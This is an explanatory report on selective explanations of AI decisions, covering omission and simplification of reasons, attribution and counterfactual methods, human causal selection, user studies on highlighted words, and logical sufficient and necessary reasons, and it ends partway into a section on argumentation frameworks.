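# Selective explanations in AI systems: choosing which reasons to present, and the risks of partial justification

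## What it means to give only some of the reasons

A selective explanation presents a chosen subset of the reasons a system produced its output and omits the others. Most explanations that outsiders get of an AI system's decisions are selective, because the system has usually taken in more information than anyone could usefully write down.

A lender might use a model that adds up risk points, and refuse a loan to anyone who scores above 7. One applicant scores 9: 3 points for high debt relative to income, 2.5 for a missed payment last year, 2 for a short credit history, 1 for several recent credit applications, and 0.5 for a change of address. In the refusal notice that US law requires, the lender names only the debt and the missed payment. Both reasons are true, and together they account for 5.5 of the 9 points, about 61%. The lender doesn't disclose that other factors contributed the remaining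 3.5 points. Without the 2 points for a short credit history, the applicant would have scored 7 and received the loan.

The example is invented and simpler than most real cases. Its points are added together, so each factor makes a definite contribution to the total.

### Reasons, explanations and justifications

Schwartzman (2008), in *Judicial Sincerity*, an essay on whether judges must believe the reasons they give, defines a reason as any consideration that supports a decision, which leaves open whether the consideration motivated anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. For example, a government may tax sugary drinks because the tax will reduce child obesity, or because several ministers have money invested in a maker of low-sugar alternatives.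 The obesity argument is equally good in both cases, but it motivated the government only in the first.

"Motivating" is an awkward word for a scoring model, since it suggests a mind that sees something as a point in favour of refusal. "Operative reason" is a safer term for a consideration that actually influenced the system's output. All five factors in the loan case are operative, including the change of address. Operative reasons can also rest on mistakes. Othello kills Desdemona because he falsely believes she has been unfaithful, so his belief explains the killing. Similarly, if the credit file wrongly records a missed payment, the operative reason is the record, since no payment was missed.

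An explanation is an account of why the system produced its output. A justification is an argument that the output is right or permitted, whether or not the system followed that argument. Miller (2017) makes the same distinction in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of research on explanation in philosophy and psychology. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, cite an earlier version of the distinction that consists of two questions: how the system arrived at its prediction, and why anyone should believe the prediction is correct. The lender explains when it writes that the debt added 3 points. It justifies when it argues that people with so much debt often default. One sentence in a letter can do both, but in working systems the explanation and the justification can differ greatly.

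A partial justification states only some of the considerations for and against a decision. Philosophers call a reason "pro tanto" when it counts to some extent but other considerations may outweigh it. High debt, for example, is a pro tanto reason to refuse a loan. If the applicant has also held the same well-paid job for ten years, a lender that mentions only the debt has not yet shown that the refusal was right, even if what it says is accurate.

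An explanation that gives only some of the reasons is selective no matter who chooses them or for whose benefit. In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) draw on psychological work on how people pick reasons, and present a subset of the model's reasoning chosen to fit what the recipient would find relevant. A lender may instead choose reasons for its own convenience.

### Leaving out, simplifying and making up

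Leaving out the credit history is different from simplifying a reason or inventing one. The lender simplifies a real reason if it writes "your debt is too high" when the model treats debt differently depending on the applicant's income and the age of the loans. It invents a reason if it blames a short time in the current job when the model does not use employment at all.

Philosophers of science have names for two of these. Sanchez Dorado's *Abstraction as Strategy* gives the usual definitions. Abstraction omits the aspects of a system that the modeller considers irrelevant, and idealization deliberately introduces falsehoods, as when economists assume perfectly rational people. The two-factor notice is an abstraction in this sense, except that the credit history it omitted was relevant.

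Simplification is the hardest of these to judge, because some false simplifications are excellent. *SIDEs* (2024), a paper on when simplified explanations deceive, compares the ideal gas law with a simplification in a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. The Dutch simplification was later dropped because it put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms instead of highways. Both simplifications distort the phenomenon, so distortion alone cannot explain what was wrong with the Dutch one. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* defends simplified explanations of opaque models on the similar ground that idealized scientific models misrepresent their targets and still give genuine understanding. Mittelstadt and colleagues add a condition that seems right, which is that people given a simplified account of a model need to know where it fails. Engineers can use Newtonian physics well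 because they know where it is inaccurate, but an applicant who receives a simplified explanation in a decision letter rarely knows this about the explanation.

One practical way to tell omissions, simplifications and inventions apart is to ask what would correct the explanation. Adding the missing factors corrects an omission, and describing a factor more exactly corrects a simplification. An invented factor has to be removed, because adding true ones leaves it in place.

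These faults can accumulate without anyone intending to deceive. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) describes LIME, a widely used method that fits a simple linear model to a complex one around a single case, say Steve's failed loan application. A straight line can lie close to a curve at one point but not everywhere, so the weights LIME gives for Steve would not hold for another applicant, Stacey. The linear model is therefore a simplification, and a lender that reports only the two largest weights adds an omission. If the line fits badly even at Steve's point, the largest weight may belong to a feature the complex model barely used. The lender would then have come close to making up a reason, despite following its procedure honestly.

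### Some test cases

A judge may believe that three legal grounds each suffice for a ruling but state only one. Schwartzman discusses a version with two grounds. Judge J prefers one, J's two colleagues reject it as legally wrong, and J writes a unanimous opinion on the other, which J also believes is sufficient. J is sincere, because J believes everything in the opinion. J is also candid if candour requires only disclosing enough to avoid knowingly misleading anyone, but not if it requires disclosing everything the judge thinks relevant. Fallon (2017), in *A Theory of Judicial Candor*, finds both the narrow and the more demanding idea in a single earlier defence of candour.

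In the terms used for the loan, J has given a partial justification, but a sound one, because the stated ground is enough to support the result alone. The opinion is weaker as an explanation of J's vote, because it omits the ground J found most compelling. If instead three grounds supported the ruling only when taken together, an opinion that stated one of them would not justify the ruling at all, even if every sentence in it were sincere.

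If the lender names only the change of address, the explanation still counts as selective, because the statement is true and the reason was operative. But it is nearly worthless, since that factor supplied only 0.5 of the 9 points, under 6%, and the applicant would still have failed with 8.5. An explanation can therefore be selective without being any good. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) proposes, as a minimum standard, that an explanation should let an observer work out how far a given input influenced or determined the output. It can do this by identifying the main factors, showing whether a change in some factor would have changed the decision, or showing why two similar cases came out differently. The change-of-address notice does none of these.

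The last case comes from Babic and colleagues, who use it to argue that understanding a system need not lead anyone to trust it. An algorithm allocates donated organs by legitimate factors, properly weighed, except that driving a red sports car cuts a patient's chance of a fair allocation by a tenth. A full explanation would expose this flaw. But suppose the hospital lists every factor except the car. The algorithm does use every factor on the list, and the list explains nearly everything it does, but the list omits the one fact that makes the allocation indefensible. The share of a decision that an explanation covers is therefore a poor guide to how much it justifies.

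### Attributions, counterfactuals and contrasts

Feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one output. In additive methods, the numbers sum to the difference between the model's output for this input and its output for a reference input. In the loan case, the reference is an applicant with none of the five problems, and the numbers are the points themselves. When features interact, a method has to divide their joint effect among them. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced SHAP, which does this using the Shapley value from game theory. The Shapley value of a feature is the change in output when that feature is added, averaged over every order in which the features can be added one at a time. Babic and colleagues illustrate the idea with a shared taxi. If Alice calls it, the fare is $10 and Bob's joining adds $10. If Bob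 calls it, the fare is $15 and Alice's joining adds $5. Alice's share is the average of $10 and $5, or $7.50, and Bob's is $12.50.

Other ways of dividing the credit are defensible, and they give different answers. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, cite a comparison of six of them on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that every method makes assumptions, such as what reference to compare with and what it means for a feature to be absent. A lender that reports "the top two factors" may therefore report different ones after switching methods, even if the model and the applicant stay the same. Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because they require the model's output for every subset of the features, and 20 features have more than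 a million subsets. Some machine-learning papers use "selective explanations" for a different idea that arose from this computational burden. Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*, use the term for detecting when an attribution computed with less work is too poor to use and improving it.

A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the outcome. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the standard example of an applicant who earned £30,000 and would have received the loan with an income of £45,000. A program finds such a change by searching for an input that gets the desired output and differs as little as possible from the real one. This does not require describing the inside of the model, which is much of the method's appeal. The explanation is selective by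 construction, because it leaves out everything held fixed. There is usually more than one counterfactual to choose from, as Wachter and colleagues stress, and the smallest change is not always the most helpful one to report. For the applicant who scored 9, removing the debt, the missed payment or the short credit history would each have been enough, but the applicant can lengthen the credit history only by waiting.

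Contrastive explanation answers the question "why this rather than that?" Miller calls what happened the fact and the expected alternative the foil. The foil is an outcome that did not occur, whereas a counterfactual explanation varies the inputs. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either. A contrast also shortens the answer. To explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", one need only say that the animal has six legs and not eight. Without the contrast, one would have to cover the eyes and wings as well. Some philosophers doubt that every why-question has a hidden foil, but people with a grievance often have one in mind. Suppose the applicant's sister has the same debts and the same missed payment, but got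 the loan because her credit history is long. If the applicant asks why the lender accepted only the sister, the answer is the credit history, which the notice does not mention.

### Why nobody gives the full account

Part of the difficulty is the amount of information. Wachter and colleagues point out that the internal state of a modern model can consist of millions of interdependent variables, and that it is extremely hard to convey this to a layperson in a form they could reason with. Explaining everyday events involves the same problem on a smaller scale. The full causal history of any physical event runs back to the Big Bang, as Miller remarks, but adults can still explain to a child why a bouncing ball stops.

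Even when a longer explanation is available, readers may not want it. Lai and colleagues review studies in which people found the output of popular explanation methods distracting, slow and mentally tiring. Producing explanations also takes time. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that a doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients, so the profession asks this of new graduates but not of experienced physicians.

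The organisation that runs the system may also withhold reasons to protect its own interests, and sometimes those of third parties. Disclosure can reveal trade secrets or other people's private data, and it can help applicants game the system by improving their score without becoming more likely to repay.

These grounds do not all justify the same omissions. Limited attention is a reason to keep the first letter short, but not to withhold the remaining factors from an applicant who asks for them. Trade secrecy is a better reason for hiding exact weights than for hiding the fact that credit history counts. Whether gaming is a concern depends on the factor. An applicant who reads that debt matters and pays some of it off becomes a safer borrower, but one who reads that a change of address matters may delay reporting the next move.

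## How people choose which reasons to mention, and whether machines should copy them

A lender that cannot report everything needs a way to choose what to report, and the obvious place to look for one is ordinary conversation. When people explain accidents, quarrels or late arrivals, they nearly always name one or two causes out of dozens. The causal selection problem is the question of how they choose which causes to name. Henne and colleagues (2021) give the example of a car that runs a red light and hits another. The crash also required the second car to be crossing on green, with no obstacle between the two, but hardly anyone would call either of those the cause.

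According to Franklin-Hall, in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, most philosophers since John Stuart Mill have thought that which causes people mention depends only on practical interests. Franklin-Hall looks for a more principled answer. Psychologists have mostly run experiments, which show that people's choices follow regular patterns. Miller surveyed these results for AI researchers, and one of the main findings was that people rarely expect an explanation to give the complete cause, and that certain biases influence which causes they pick.

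### Five criteria and one crash

Much of this research uses stories about accidents. In the best known, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, Mr Jones drives home from work, goes through a yellow light and dies when a truck hits his car. The teenager driving the truck has taken drugs. The story is only a few paragraphs long, but its causal chain has more than 20 events and 30 causes.

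Three more details help to separate the criteria. Suppose Jones took an unusual route along the beach to enjoy the view, as he does in one version of the story. Suppose also that the junction was icy because someone had deliberately sprayed water on the road, a detail from a later experiment. Finally, suppose that the yellow light is shorter at this junction than elsewhere, a detail invented for this example.

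Kahneman and Tversky asked participants to imagine being Jones's relatives and to complete a sentence beginning "if only". Those who had read the beach version tended to undo the choice of route, while those who had read that Jones took his normal route but left early tended to undo the early departure. *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution* (Hilton and Slugoski, 1986) turns this preference for the unusual into a theory that people explain an event by citing the abnormal condition. Asked why the space shuttle Challenger exploded, people mention the faulty seals and leave out the oxygen in the atmosphere, because every launch has oxygen and few have faulty seals. The theory predicts that Jones's family will say he died because he took the beach road. However, a condition is abnormal only relative to some norm. The beach road was unusual for Jones, but a court would probably cite the drugs, because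 driving on drugs breaks the law.

People tend to prefer explanations that cite deliberate acts. In the icy road experiment, participants rated a person deliberately spraying the road as a better explanation of the accident than an accidental spill, and a spill as better than a storm. They traced the crash back through the ice to the person who intended to put it there, and treated that person as the cause.

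Changeability has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Psychologists usually mean how readily people imagine a past event going differently. In one study, a Mr Bianchi comes home late to find his wife unconscious, and she later dies. He was late because of three events outside his control and because he chose to stop at a bar. Participants overwhelmingly imagined him not stopping at the bar, wherever the stop came in the sequence. AI researchers more often mean what the recipient of the explanation can still change. The authority that runs the junction can change the length of the yellow light.

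People also choose reasons by their relevance to the question, as in the contrastive explanations described earlier. Germund Hesslow, whose 1988 essay *The Problem of Causal Selection* gave the subject its name, argued that an explanation accounts for a difference between one object and others chosen for comparison. Lipton, a philosopher of science, independently reached a similar view, that to explain why P happened rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q not happening. Suppose the driver ahead of Jones took the same road over the same ice but crossed on green. If someone asks why Jones crashed and the driver ahead didn't, the answer is that Jones entered on yellow, since the route and the ice were the same for both.

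The last criterion is what the listener already knows. Slugoski and colleagues, in *Attribution in Conversational Context*, tested whether speakers adjust for this. As Miller describes the study, participants read a police report about George, who had been charged with assault after a school fight, and then explained the assault to a listener. Some believed the listener already knew about George, while others believed the listener knew about the circumstances of the fight. Participants tended to cite an abnormal factor that they thought the listener hadn't heard about. If Jones's widow already knows about the route, the ice and the light, the explanation should mention that the truck driver had taken drugs.

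The five criteria therefore pick out five causes: the beach road, the person who sprayed the water, the short yellow light, Jones's entering on yellow, and the drugs. Because all five are true, someone free to choose the criterion could direct attention to Jones, a stranger, the road authority or the truck driver without lying.

Hesslow thought the disagreement was only apparent. "What are being selected are essentially questions," he wrote, and once the question is fixed, relevance settles the answer. This seems right about the crash, since the widow and the road authority want to know different things. But it helps less with an AI system, whose users often receive an explanation without asking a specific question. The designer then has to guess the question, and that guess largely determines which reasons appear.

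### The argument from human practice

Some AI researchers have taken these findings as a design rule. Forrest, Sripada and colleagues (2021), in *Are contrastive explanations useful?*, for example, start from the claim that useful explanations of machine-learning decisions are selective, contrastive and social, and describe an algorithm that produces selective and contrastive ones. The argument behind the rule goes roughly like this:

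1. People explain things to each other selectively.
2. Explanations should suit the people who receive them.
3. So AI systems should explain their outputs selectively.

The first premise is true within limits, but most of the evidence for it comes from short stories about accidents and other people's behaviour. People may not treat a credit score the same way. Woodward (2026) also argues, in *What Explains Causal Selection*, that selecting a cause is only one of many kinds of causal judgment. A mechanic selects one cause when telling a customer that the battery is dead, but goes through a long list of possible causes when a repair fails.

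Some of the regularities are also mistakes. In experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, participants explained a patient's symptoms by either one disease or several separate ones. They tended to choose the single disease even when they had information showing that the combination was more likely, and chose the combination only when it was much more likely. Miller suggests that designers of a system meant to generate trust might give simplicity as much weight as likelihood, or even more. That seems like bad advice for any system that is sometimes wrong, because users would trust it for a reason unrelated to its accuracy.

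The second premise depends on what "suit" means. An explanation can please its readers, help them understand the system, or help them make better decisions, and it can do one of these without doing the others. Miller describes a study by Kulesza and colleagues in which people received song recommendations with explanations that varied in soundness (whether they were correct) and completeness (whether they gave all the underlying causes). Explanations that were both sound and complete gave people the most accurate picture of how the recommender worked, though they took more effort. Explanations that were sound but incomplete, which are close to what this report calls selective explanations, were the least popular and led to more requests for clarification. Kulesza and colleagues advised designers to be sound, be complete and not overwhelm people, but Miller points out that the third conflicts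 with the first two.

Even if both premises hold, they establish little. Limited attention already forces short explanations to leave out most inputs, whatever people do in conversation. Human practice could add a way of choosing what to leave out, but the crash example shows that it offers at least five conflicting ways.

Lai and colleagues raise a more serious problem with their own approach. When people explain themselves, they rarely aim to help the listener find their mistakes. Someone who explains why they were late is usually trying to be understood or forgiven, not to provide evidence about whether they are generally unreliable. A loan officer who uses a model needs that kind of evidence about the model, because some of its predictions are wrong and the officer has to work out which.

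*A conversational model of causal explanation* (Hilton, 1991) separates explaining an event from judging what someone is like, which suggests why everyday criteria are a poor fit for choosing which of a model's reasons to present. Suppose Paul helps Linda today, although he has hardly ever helped her before. He helps almost everyone else, and almost everyone else helps Linda. Something about today explains his help, but Paul still seems to be a helpful person. People explain the event by looking for what differs between cases, and they judge Paul's character by looking for what stays the same. A user deciding how far to rely on a model is doing something closer to judging character. If the lender's model learned from ten-year-old incomes, that fault affects accepted and refused applicants alike, so an explanation built on the differences between them would leave it in the background.

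This is a good objection to copying the usual aims of human explanation, but not to selecting reasons at all. Lai and colleagues propose basing the selection criterion on what the recipient is trying to do. A loan officer assessing risk would see the features that officers consider relevant. An applicant who wants to be accepted next time would see the features that are easiest to change, and an engineer looking for bugs would see those the model should not be using. In the earlier example of an applicant with 9 risk points, the officer might see the debt and the missed payment, the applicant might see the debt and the recent credit applications, and the engineer might see the change of address.

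### Testing selection on film reviews

Lai and colleagues also ran the main early test of whether such selection helps. They asked people to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, with help from a language model called BERT. They trained the model for this task on only 200 reviews so that it would make mistakes, and it classified 85.2% of the test reviews correctly. For each review, they used LIME to score each word's contribution to the model's prediction, and highlighted the ten highest-scoring words in blue if they counted towards "positive" and red if towards "negative".

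A second, much smaller model predicted which of the highlighted words the reader would consider relevant. To train it, the researchers had people mark the relevant words in ten sample reviews. The marked words served as positive examples, and an equal number of randomly chosen unmarked words served as negative ones, which gave about 100 labels per person. The model represented each word by 100 numbers, chosen so that words with similar uses have similar numbers. It then used logistic regression to turn a weighted sum of those numbers into a probability that the word was relevant. If someone marked "amazing", the model would therefore probably treat "wonderful" as relevant too. If the model predicted that a highlighted word was irrelevant, the display turned the word grey but left it legible.

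The comparison group saw all ten highlights in colour. Ten words are a small part of most reviews, so both groups received selective explanations. The experiments therefore compare two ways of selecting words: by their weight in the model alone, or by weight and then by relevance to the reader. They don't show how a selective explanation compares with a complete one.

Study 1 had 118 participants in three groups. One group gave no input and saw the original highlights. A second picked relevant words freely from the sample reviews, and a third agreed or disagreed with the words LIME had highlighted. Everyone then judged the same 20 reviews, half of which the model had got wrong. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.09) or in over-reliance (p = 0.06), which is how often participants agreed with the model when it was wrong. If anything, the group that picked words freely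 did slightly worse. Both groups with personalised highlights rated the AI as more useful and felt they understood it better, although the gain in understanding was only borderline significant for the free-choice group. Both groups also found the study more mentally demanding, probably because marking words was extra work.

The free-choice group's results show how a model of the user's beliefs can go wrong. Its members marked an average of only 11.1 different words each, compared with 51.9 in the group that reviewed LIME's choices. Their ten most common choices were all positive words, such as "masterpiece" and "good". With so little to learn from, the small model greyed out "best" and "like", which almost anyone would consider relevant to whether a review is positive.

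In Study 2, none of the 161 participants marked any words. The researchers trained one relevance model for everyone, using the majority opinions of the Study 1 participants who had reviewed LIME's choices. Two of the four groups saw randomly drawn reviews, again with the model wrong on half of them. Their results were:

| | Original highlights | Irrelevant words greyed out |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of participants' judgments | 74.6% | 81.8% |
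| Agreement with the model overall | 69.0% | 63.3% |
| Agreement with the model when it was wrong | 44.4% | 31.5% |

All three differences were statistically significant. Since the model was right on exactly half the reviews, we can also calculate from the table that people agreed with its correct predictions 93.6% of the time with the original highlights and 95.1% with the greyed ones. Participants therefore rejected more of the wrong predictions without becoming more sceptical of the right ones, which is what we would want from an explanation.

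The size of the benefit depends on how often the model is wrong. The model's normal error rate was 14.8%, compared with 50% in the experiment. If people behaved the same way at the normal rate, their accuracy would rise from about 88% to 91%, less than half the improvement in the experiment. This estimate is rough, since people might pay less attention when errors are rarer.

The other two groups in Study 2 judged the 20 reviews from Study 1, and the greyed highlights again made no significant difference to accuracy or over-reliance. The trend was slightly in the wrong direction. Lai and colleagues attribute this to the sample, because participants' mistakes in Study 1 were concentrated on two of the reviews. The random reviews are probably the better guide, but the positive result then comes from about 80 people doing one fairly easy task. The study also had no group that saw the model's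 predictions without highlights, so it cannot show that greyed highlights are better than none. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) says it is still unclear whether explanations improve decisions more than the prediction alone does.

Participants in Study 2 also felt they understood the model better, but they did not rate it more useful. Lai and colleagues conclude that the higher usefulness ratings in Study 1 came from letting participants influence the explanation, not from the selected highlights.

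### Whether greying out hides a faulty model

At least two things could explain why playing down some of a model's reasons would help people notice its errors.

One possible explanation is that the greyed highlights were a better guide to the review. When the model was wrong, only 35.9% of the original highlighted words supported the correct answer, and greying out the irrelevant ones raised this to 43.5%. The model had been relying on words that had nothing to do with the film. On this account, greying them out helped partly because it drew readers' attention to evidence about the film, even though it showed them less of what the model had used.

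The other is that the grey words served as a warning. In one positive review the model had classified as negative, the words counting towards "negative" included "this" and "to". A reader who sees the model relying on "to" has good reason to doubt it, and greying the word could make the problem easier to notice. Lai and colleagues suggest that the greyed words may work this way, by contrasting the model's reasoning with the reader's own.

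If the first of these is right, a designer could delete the grey words and keep the benefit, but if the second is right, deleting them would remove the most useful part of the explanation. The experiments can't settle which is right because the grey words were always visible, so the results support greying words out but not hiding them.

Other research gives some reason to worry about hiding irrelevant considerations. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) describes a study in which a digital assistant suggested directions and explained them, sometimes with a diagram of its decision rules. When participants should reject a suggestion, its explanation included an irrelevant consideration, such as rush-hour traffic. A filter that kept only relevant considerations would have removed the clue participants needed. The same problem arises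 with the organ-allocation algorithm that penalised drivers of red sports cars. No panel of doctors or patients would list car colour as relevant to who should receive a kidney, so a relevance filter would probably hide it from everyone except an auditor who had asked for suspicious features.

Filtering by relevance also tends to leave an explanation that sounds sensible, whether or not the model is. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier findings that people tend to believe long written explanations without checking them closely if they sound plausible. The quality of the filter also depends on the beliefs it learns from. Lai and colleagues note that their participants had reasonable intuitions about film reviews, and that the benefit might not appear if the people giving input knew little about the task. In medicine or lending, a filter trained on laypeople's opinions could remove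 a valid predictor that seems strange and keep a useless one that seems familiar.

Lai and colleagues recognise that selection can conflict with faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation represents what the model did. Where faithfulness is critical, they suggest keeping the original explanation intact and adding highlights to the parts the reader is likely to consider relevant. That seems the safer default for anyone whose job includes catching the model's errors. An applicant reading a refusal letter doesn't have that job, but may still want to know if the lender's model used something absurd.

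Another option is to change the model so that explanations can leave out less of its reasoning. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg and colleagues (2026) choose a model's features partly by how understandable users rate them. This doesn't guarantee that the reasons will make sense. One of the resulting explanations lists "No internet service", the entry for streaming films, as one reason for predicting that a customer will stay with a company. The words are clear, but it is hard to see why this would keep anyone as a customer. The researchers want feedback from users before drawing conclusions about the effect of such explanations.

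### How much people want to see

If selective explanations suit people because people explain selectively, we would expect people to prefer them. Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, tested this with 698 participants in the United States. Each participant read one of six scenarios in which an AI system made a decision, such as refusing a loan, diagnosing an illness or recommending a film, and ranked six kinds of explanation. A "complete" explanation listed all the relevant features. Three shorter ones gave only the features needed to contrast the person affected with someone who got the opposite outcome, with their own past, or with a hypothetical change in their circumstances. The other two compared the person with people who got the same outcome, one briefly and one in detail.

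Overall, participants ranked the complete explanation highest for sufficiency, understandability, usefulness, trust and general preference. They found it harder to tell which information in it was important, but thought it helped them most to understand the decision. For the refused loan, however, they preferred the explanation that stated what would have led to approval and the one that compared the applicant with a successful applicant. Someone who has been refused a loan probably cares more about how to get one than about the full set of factors, which fits the idea of choosing the criterion according to the recipient's goal.

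These are stated preferences about imagined decisions, from 2022 surveys, and they don't show that anyone understood or decided better. The design also makes it hard to isolate the effect of length, because every explanation that contrasted the person with a different outcome was also short. Participants saw all six explanations together, so they could see what the short ones left out, whereas a real applicant usually gets only one.

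The written comments suggest another reason for caution. In 135 responses, participants justified their rankings by citing particular features, often ones they already believed were important. "Income matters," one person wrote about the loan. Such readers may favor a selective explanation because it matches their beliefs, whether or not it gives the real reasons for the decision.

Ahn and colleagues also say the earlier film-review study suggests that letting users contribute to explanations reduces over-reliance. But the reduction appeared in Study 2, where participants contributed nothing, and not in Study 1, where two of the three groups contributed.

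Studies that vary the number or choice of reasons and measure how people use them give mixed results. In *Comparables XAI* (2026), participants estimated house prices and salaries using similar cases with known values. The most helpful version also showed how to adjust each value for the differences between the cases. Its benefit was clearest with two or three comparison cases and seemed to level off at three or four. This supports keeping explanations short, although comparison cases are not quite the same as reasons.

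*CoAX* (2026) suggests otherwise, though its results come from simulated users. Without an explanation, these users understood the AI less well when they saw more features of a case. When they also saw how much each feature contributed to the output, seeing more features improved their understanding. If real people behave similarly, some apparent information overload comes from showing people facts without telling them how those facts affected the output.

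Choosing reasons to suit the listener may not reduce over-reliance on AI. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that compared the AI's suggestion with the answer the user was likely to give. People in conversation also choose reasons based on what the listener believes. Participants over-relied on the AI about as much as those given ordinary one-sided explanations. Earlier research had found that people follow wrong advice less often if they commit to an answer before seeing the explanation, but that advantage did not appear with the contrastive explanations. The researchers suspect that these were more persuasive because they directly explained why the user's own choice was worse.

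*AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews two further results on over-reliance. In one study, people were less likely to rely on incorrect answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and least likely when they saw the complete solution. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task without it. This could explain why neither short nor long explanations are consistently better. Leaving out reasons makes an explanation quicker to read, but it makes the answer harder to check if the missing reasons would have exposed a mistake.

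## Sufficient, necessary and stable sets of reasons

Reasons can be chosen because they are relevant to the reader, or because together they are enough to produce the decision. Whether they are enough depends only on the system's rule. Logicians have defined this exactly for classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories such as "approve" and "refuse". Their definitions allow only one set of reasons for some decisions and more than a hundred sets for others.

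### The definitions, and a rule with three facts

Suppose a system gives the output f(x) for a case x, which has a list of features.

- A set S of those features is sufficient if f(y) = f(x) for every case y that has the same values as x on S, whatever its other values.
- A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature from it leaves a set that is no longer sufficient.
- A feature is necessary if changing it alone would change the output.

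A hypothetical lender approves applicants who have a regular income (A) and either a guarantor (B) or savings (C). For an applicant who has all three, {A, B} is sufficient, because income and a guarantor secure the loan with or without savings. It is also minimal, since neither is enough alone. The same is true of {A, C}. Only A is necessary, because the applicant could lack either B or C and still be approved with the other. But A is not sufficient, because the lender refuses people who have only an income. A letter that mentions only the income therefore gives the one necessary reason without showing why the lender approved the loan.

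If every feature has two possible values and every combination can occur, the necessary features are exactly those that appear in every sufficient set. Changing a feature can't affect the output if some sufficient set omits that feature. If every sufficient set includes it, the other features together don't guarantee the output, so changing this one must reverse the output.

*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) uses "sufficient reason" for what this report calls a minimal sufficient set, and proves that every decision has at least one. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) extends necessity to groups of features. The applicant could lose the guarantor or the savings but not both, so the necessary reasons are A and "B or C". Together, they restate the whole rule as it applies to this applicant.

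A minimal set need not be the shortest one. In an example from the same paper, a university's model rejects an applicant. One minimal sufficient set contains a failed essay and a failed interview. Another contains the failed interview, a score below 1450 on the SAT admissions test and middling grades. The second set is longer but still minimal, because none of its three reasons can be removed without making the set insufficient.

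Lawyers have a related test for causes. Rotolo and Sartor (2023), in *Argumentation and explanation in the law*, trace it to the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who define a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set. The guarantor passes because {A, B} would not be sufficient without it, even though the applicant could have used savings instead. The test excludes facts that no sufficient set needs, but it admits both B and C and gives no reason to prefer either.

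The phrase "whatever its other values" also covers combinations of features that can't occur. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) adapts the definition so that these impossible cases don't count against a set. If our lender accepts guarantors only from people with a regular income, {B} is sufficient by itself, though an applicant who doesn't know the policy couldn't tell. A reason that gives an exact number can also be more specific than the decision required. For example, an applicant who earns £45,000 may have needed only £30,000. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) describes weaker sufficient reasons that leave out such irrelevant detail and so convey more about the decision. For this applicant, "you earn at least £30,000" is more useful than "you earn £45,000".

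### From one set to 126

The applicant scored 9 risk points when the limit was 7. The refusal depended on each of three factors (the debt, the missed payment and the short credit history), so under these definitions all three are necessary. They add up to 7.5 points, enough for a refusal without the other two factors, so they form the only minimal sufficient set. The lender left the credit history out of its notice, so the reasons it gave were not sufficient.

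Now take a fund that awards a grant to anyone who meets at least five of nine equally weighted criteria, and an applicant who meets all nine. Any five criteria are sufficient and no four are, so the number of minimal sufficient sets is the number of ways to choose five things from nine:

9! / (5! × 4!) = 126

No criterion is necessary, because an applicant who lost one would still meet eight. Each criterion appears in 70 of the 126 sets of five. Two sets can share only one criterion, so two officials could each give five true reasons for the same award, just enough to justify it, and have only one in common. Feature attribution doesn't rank any criterion above the others either, since the Shapley value gives each one a ninth of the credit.

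Logic alone gives no basis for choosing among these sets, so whoever chooses has to rely on something else, such as what the applicant wants to know or what the fund would rather talk about. For this rule, the fund can avoid the choice by writing "you met all nine criteria and needed five". That is shorter than any of the 126 lists and leaves nothing out, but it works only because the rule is simple and the criteria count equally.

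Most learned models have no such summary. Even decision trees, which reach an output through a series of simple tests and are considered easy to follow, can have exponentially many sufficient reasons for a single case. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that there can be exponentially many of even the shortest ones. The paper concludes that a single sufficient reason is not informative enough, and proposes summarising the whole collection by listing which features are relevant to it. For the grant, that summary would list all nine criteria as relevant and none as necessary.

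The choice of set can also hide discrimination. Suppose a lender approves people with a regular income who either have savings or are men, and a man with both income and savings applies. The sets {income, savings} and {income, man} are both minimal and sufficient. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) concludes that when a protected characteristic appears in some of the minimal sets but not all, the decision itself is not biased, but the classifier must be biased in some other case. Here, the lender would have approved the same applicant as a woman. But because {income, man} is minimal, income alone doesn't guarantee approval, so the lender must refuse someone who has an income. That person can't be a man, since the lender approves every man with an income, and would have got the loan as one. A lender that reports only income and savings gives a true and sufficient set of reasons, but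 doesn't disclose that its model discriminates by sex.

### When arguments attack one another

In all these rules, the reasons support the same conclusion, but a legal decision usually also has to address objections. Computer scientists represent this with argumentation frameworks, which Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. A framework is a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. A set of arguments is admissible if its members don't attack one another and, whenever an outside argument attacks a member, some member attacks that argument in return.

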